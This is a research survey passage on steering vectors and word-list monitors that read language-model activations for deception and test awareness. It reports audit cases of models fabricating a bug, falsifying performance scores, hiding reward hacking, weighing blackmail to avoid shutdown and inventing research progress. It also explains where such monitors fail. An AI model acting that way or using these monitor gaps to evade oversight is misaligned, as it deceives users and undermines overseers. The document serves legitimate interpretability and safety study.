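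Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that steering doesn't always require alignment. Nadaf steered six models with vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked even though the logit lens didn't show the right answer at any layer. In only 3, the logit lens showed the right answer but steering failed. Some vectors that produced the right answer over 90 per cent of the time gave incoherent lists of words when projected onto the vocabulary. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32.

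The two results are compatible because Billa's vectors push the model towards one fixed word, while an antonym vector has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". No single token's direction could do that, so the vector has to influence what the later layers compute, which it can do without resembling any answer. Most forms of conduct are more like the antonym task. Being honest, for example, rarely involves saying "honest" and requires different words in every conversation.

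### When conduct changes

In games with payoffs, researchers can measure a model's decisions separately from its wording. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that adding an altruism vector made a model sound more altruistic and act more generously towards the other player. An altruism vector wouldn't obviously promote the words for a larger sum of money, so this is a change in behaviour. Steering away from altruism had weaker effects, and at high strength it made the model offer *more* in two of the games, so the vector isn't a simple scale from selfish to generous.

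Steering works better for some targets than for others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on average for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1, perhaps because a single vector can't supply the necessary knowledge.

Vectors built from word clues can change behaviour too. Wang, Cowley and colleagues made one by contrasting clues for "honest" with clues for "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep", and made another for "refusal" in the same way. They tested the honesty vector on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts in which users made leading claims, and scored from 0 to 2 whether the model gave an accurate answer instead of agreeing. The honesty vector raised the average score from 0.39 to 1.54, while a vector built from ordinary multiple-choice pairs raised it to 1.24. On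 harmful requests, the refusal vector raised the refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66, compared with 1.36 for a vector built from multiple-choice pairs. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used several clue words per behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction for the single word "honest" would have the same effect.

The best evidence that such words affect behaviour comes from removing their directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles when interrupted. They cut off about ten thousand task transcripts partway through, added a question such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained the model only on the reflection that followed. They then tested the model without interrupting it, so it never wrote a reflection.

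One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and edited the code to create one. The model had to summarise the agent's progress, and a grader scored each summary from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays in which the model had a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. Training greatly lowered the dishonesty scores in both tests.

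After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens's readout before the model began to answer. Gurnee and colleagues took the ethics and reflection words that had risen most and removed their directions, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Average dishonesty score | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
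|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions undid nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged. In the second, the trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the untrained model's also rose, by 0.10, so the trained model kept 0.25 of its original 0.33 advantage. Most of what it had learned for those role-plays must therefore depend on something other than these directions.

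The direction for a word such as "honest" can therefore influence whether a model tells the truth, even when the word never appears in the reply. It doesn't always have this effect, though. The untrained model sometimes admitted the fabrication, and it did so just as often without these directions, perhaps because they were barely active in it. The experiment removed the directions for many words at once, so it doesn't measure what "honest" contributes by itself. It also doesn't show that *adding* these directions would make an untrained model honest, since the training may also have taught later layers to respond to them.

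### Different directions, same effect

Even a reliable change in behaviour does not establish what a direction means. Suppose some behaviour depends only on the first of three numbers in an activation. Adding (1, 3, 0) or (1, 0, 3) then changes that behaviour equally, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. One might also make the text more formal and the other more cheerful. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so two directions with the same effect on one behaviour can differ in many more ways.

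In practice, vectors that point in different directions can steer a model towards the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues used different prompts to make vectors for the same behaviour, and these steered about equally well even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a vector that worked on several datasets, although it pointed in a different direction from the vectors made from those datasets. In that work, the size of the effect depended mainly on where the researchers applied a vector, not on where they had obtained it.

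The extra parts of a vector can matter in a new setting. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for writing traits to two new tasks, writing summaries and emails. The vector for second-person narration transferred poorly, while the one for tweet-like style had a much stronger effect than before. The vectors may have captured versions of the traits specific to the original task.

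Wang, Cowley and colleagues used a second set of prompts to test whether their honesty vectors also made a model more contrary. An honest model and a merely contrary one both disagree when a user makes a false claim, so prompts containing false claims can't distinguish them. In the second set, agreement was appropriate, as when a user remarks that exercise is good for the heart. The score for unwarranted disagreement rose from 0.12 to 0.30 with the clue vector and to 0.62 with the multiple-choice vector. Both vectors had made the model more contrary as well as more accurate, especially the multiple-choice vector.

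## What goes wrong when a monitor watches for words such as "deception" or "evaluation"?

Unlike steering, monitoring leaves a model's activations alone. A monitor reads them while the model works and raises an alarm when something looks suspicious. The simplest kind uses a vocabulary lens and a list of words:

1. Choose the tokens to watch for, such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick".
2. Choose which layers and text positions to read, and get the lens's score for each token there.
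3. Combine the scores into one number, for example by adding up the tokens' probabilities, and perhaps subtract the result for a second list of unrelated or opposite words.
4. Raise an alarm if the number is above a threshold.

A token can score highly in step 2 for any of the reasons that "True" can, and the later steps don't show which reason applies.

### A model that marks the tests it notices

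The most detailed test of such a monitor concerns the word "evaluation". Models sometimes behave better when they notice they are being tested, so developers check their written reasoning for signs that they have noticed. But a model can notice a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them unprompted 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

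To check whether a monitor works, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognized as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers to those prompts. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to keep adding the symbol but to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers used the symbol as the label. They built the monitors on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant, and applied them to activations from before the symbol appeared.

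The label seems reasonable. When the system prompt said the model was one of the company's, the model added the symbol to 5.0 per cent of its answers to a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also announced an evaluation, the figure rose to 94.3 per cent. When the prompt said there was no evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of answers on every dataset.

Without such a statement, the model reacted mostly to exam-like questions. It marked 99.7 per cent of its answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions but only 14.8 per cent of its replies in conversations collected from real users. It reacted much less to the safety tests on which the original model tended to express suspicion of the user's motives. A monitor could therefore do badly in this study and still detect that kind of suspicion.

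### Long lists and short lists

The longest lists had 46 words for evaluation, including "test", "score", "trial" and "fake", and 23 for deployment (ordinary use), including "user", "real", "help" and "product". With the Jacobian lens, Donnelly and colleagues computed

score = average over layers of [log P(evaluation words) − log P(deployment words)]

where *P* is the total probability that the lens gives to a list. They also tried minimal lists containing only "evaluation" and "deployment", in one to three spellings each. Another list came from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It has just two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and its score subtracts the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar".

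The difference between the two long lists did best of the 22 word-based scores. The table compares it with the two-word list, the best of ten trained probes, and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The figures are AUROCs for predicting the symbol from the last token before the model starts to reason.

| Prompts | Long lists | Two words | Best probe | Activation oracle |
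|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations from real users (WildChat) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with added signs of a test (EvalAwareBench) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Harmful requests with placeholders (Triggers) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

None of these detectors is reliable, and the figures probably overstate their performance, because the researchers used the same four datasets to pick the best position and the best version of each method. To check the probes, they applied the same layer selection to twelve neutral directions. At this position, the 95th percentile for those directions was 0.692, above the best probe's median. The long lists scored slightly higher than 0.692, but it would be fairer to compare them with many random word lists of the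 same length.

The two-word list, "fictional" and "simulation", looked much better in its original test. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 and compared its scores with the output of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. The scores separated positions that the descriptions flagged as test-aware from other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. However, agreement between two readouts of the same activations is an easier standard than predicting what a model does, since both readouts can be wrong in the same way. The two words may also suit a staged office scenario better than a multiple-choice exam.

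The position at which the monitor takes its readout matters at least as much as the word list it uses. On the conversations from real users, the long lists' AUROC was 0.242 at the first token of the user's message, 0.821 just before the reasoning, and 0.477 halfway through the reasoning.

The reasoning problems show that a good score can be misleading. Each prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. At that first token, the long lists scored 0.975 and the two-word list scored 0.022. Both separated the two opening words almost perfectly, but in opposite directions, and before the model had read the problem. If the researchers had reported only the long lists' score at that token, the lists would have looked like an excellent detector of test awareness.

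### Ordinary words on the lists

Many of the listed words are common in text that has nothing to do with evaluating a model. "Test" raises the score when a patient asks about a blood test. "User" lowers it when a programmer has a bug in a table of user accounts, and "real" lowers it when a buyer wants advice on real estate.

Subtracting the log probability of the deployment words from that of the evaluation words can therefore hide a signal as well as remove noise. Suppose the lens gives the evaluation words a total probability of 4 per cent and the deployment words 1 per cent. The score is the natural log of their ratio, log 4, or about 1.4. If the prompt also includes text about user accounts and the deployment words rise to 8 per cent, the score drops to −0.7, although the evidence of test awareness hasn't changed.

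Donnelly and colleagues searched the original Qwen model's written reasoning for forms of "evaluate", "benchmark" and "assessment", and found at least one in 70 per cent of 38,403 transcripts. A language model that judged samples of the same reasoning found that Qwen suspected a test or recognised a test question in at most 29 per cent, weighted by dataset size. Routine language, such as a plan to evaluate an expression, presumably accounts for most of the gap. This search was of text, but a lens has the same difficulty when the text causes such words to appear in its readout.

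### Mentioning, forbidding and quoting

A prompt can also put a watched word into the readout by naming it. In Gurnee and colleagues' sentence-copying experiments, naming a concept brought it to the top of the readout nearly as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude *not* to think about the concept brought it there about as often as just naming it. The concept appeared less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task, but still more often than when the prompt didn't name it, in which case it almost never appeared.

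Safety instructions often name what they forbid. A system prompt that says "never deceive the user" might raise the readout for "deceive" in every conversation, including honest ones. Nobody has tested this case, but the evaluation study has a similar one. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the long lists' AUROC on conversations from real users fell from 0.821 to 0.663. The word "evaluation" may have become less informative because it was now in every prompt, but the announcement also changed which answers carried the symbol.

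Telling a model not to think about something can also bring new words into the readout. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence after being told not to think about something such as the Golden Gate Bridge, words beginning with "fail" reached the readout's top five in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" did in 82 per cent. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the same thing. A monitor that watches for signs of failure would raise an alarm even though the model had copied the sentence perfectly.

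Role-play causes similar false alarms. When a system prompt asked Sonnet 4.5 to play a character, "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of the model's turn. "Fictional" is one of the two words on the evaluation monitor's list, so a user who asks for a pirate's opinion could set off the monitor. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary discussion of fiction could do the same and suggest having a language model filter out such cases.

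This problem predates lenses. In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues studied how classifiers treat people who repeat a hateful or false claim to reject it. They used pairs of posts, one making the claim and one answering it. On average, the two posts shared a run of 3.4 words. When asked directly whether a post used or mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of replies to misinformation.

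These mistakes carried over to moderation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies in which it had confused mention with use, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others. A smaller classifier built to detect fake news flagged 98 per cent of the corrections. It also caught nearly all the misinformation, so it would have scored very well on a test set without corrections.

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, but a fixed list of words can't use such an explanation. Detectors trained on activations can have the same problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that probes for harmful requests often flagged harmless questions that contained alarming words.

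Even when a monitor detects a concept that the model really is using, the model may be applying it to someone else's conduct. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The Jacobian lens displayed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", apparently because the model had recognised the results as a planted attempt to manipulate it. The model then ignored the results and told the user about research progress it had made up. A deception monitor would have been right to raise an alarm, but the words it responded to probably described the search results rather than the model's reply.

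### What a word list misses

Some concepts have no single token to put on the list. "Prompt injection", the name for that kind of planted text, appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", and either word alone is more likely to come from ordinary text about programming or medicine. Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 prompts, each with an unspoken intermediate concept one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens's success rate fell sharply as the concept got longer, and averaging the tokens' scores didn't help. The whole-word template lens did about equally well at every length.

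It is often hard to know which words a monitor should watch for. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for training, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the readout contained "reward" and "bias", which did not appear in the readout of a comparison model. A monitor using a list of words for deception would have missed this sign, and few people would put "bias" on a general list of warning words.

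A model may also misbehave without any related word appearing in the lens's readout. When Claude wrapped lines to the right length, it used information that the lens didn't display. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might become just as automatic if training reinforced it enough. Their warning is based on an analogy rather than an observed case, but in the party-game study, features labelled for deception did not activate during most of the lies.

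Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator readouts from six transcripts and asked it to assess claims about what the model had been thinking. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 42. The Jacobian lens displayed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator called this evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive" and scored 4.5 out of 10, while an investigator given full-sentence descriptions scored 10. On four of the six transcripts, the two did about equally well. The comparison is biased towards the descriptions, because researchers had used them to establish the correct answers.

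### What the audits found

Despite these problems, readable words have given useful warnings. In an internal test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens displayed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, then "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. In another test, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens displayed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

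A third case, in which the model silently corrected a calculator's wrong answer, is less clear. "Hiding" appeared in the readout before the wrong answer came back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared after the wrong answer arrived, which fits concealment better, though the prompt could have contributed to that too.

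They also tested a fixed word list on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The list included "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden". They used 40 ordinary coding requests as prompts, such as one for a function that checks credit card numbers. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted how many listed words reached the top ten at that token. The counts were high for the cheating model and close to zero for a comparison model.

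The words were already prominent before the model had practised any cheating, when it had only trained on documents describing ways to cheat. The readout may therefore partly reflect the topic of those documents rather than bad intentions. Practice then strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, which suggests that the signal also follows the model's disposition to some extent. Either way, the list identified a model worth investigating further.

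The strongest evidence that watched words can matter comes from a test in which an AI assistant discovers that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5's readout contained "fake" and "fictional" early on, and "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before its turn, but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Flagging "threatening" would have shown what the model was considering, or perhaps only what the emails were about, but it would have been a false alarm for blackmail.

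Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "mock". The model wrote that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. So at least some of these words stood for something that affected the model's decision. However, the researchers had chosen the tokens from readouts of the same six prompts, so the result doesn't show how well a list prepared in advance would have worked.

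The lens also takes little compute, since it needs one matrix multiplication per layer and its matrices need computing only once per model. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it for flagging transcripts for review, but they say they aren't comfortable claiming that watching these readouts is sufficient.

### Rare deception, many alarms

Whether reviewers can cope with the flags depends on how rare the behaviour is. The audit cases can't tell us this, because researchers selected them for being interesting. Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 100,000 conversations, the model deceives the user in 100. A monitor catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, which is 1,998 conversations. The share of alarms that are real is

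90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4 per cent

Reviewers would read about 22 innocent conversations for each deceptive one. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 0.1 per cent, or about 100 conversations, but also cut the real cases caught to 50. A third of the alarms would then be real, and half of the deception would be missed.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of positions the monitor reads. If each position has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and the positions are independent, a conversation with 1,000 positions has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Neighbouring positions tend to raise alarms together, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that works for single positions can still be far too loose for whole conversations.

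A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reads the 2,088 flagged conversations from the first version of the example, keeps 80 per cent of the real cases and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 72 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so about 42 per cent of the remaining flags are real. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A second word list probably would, but a reader of the whole conversation can use the context.
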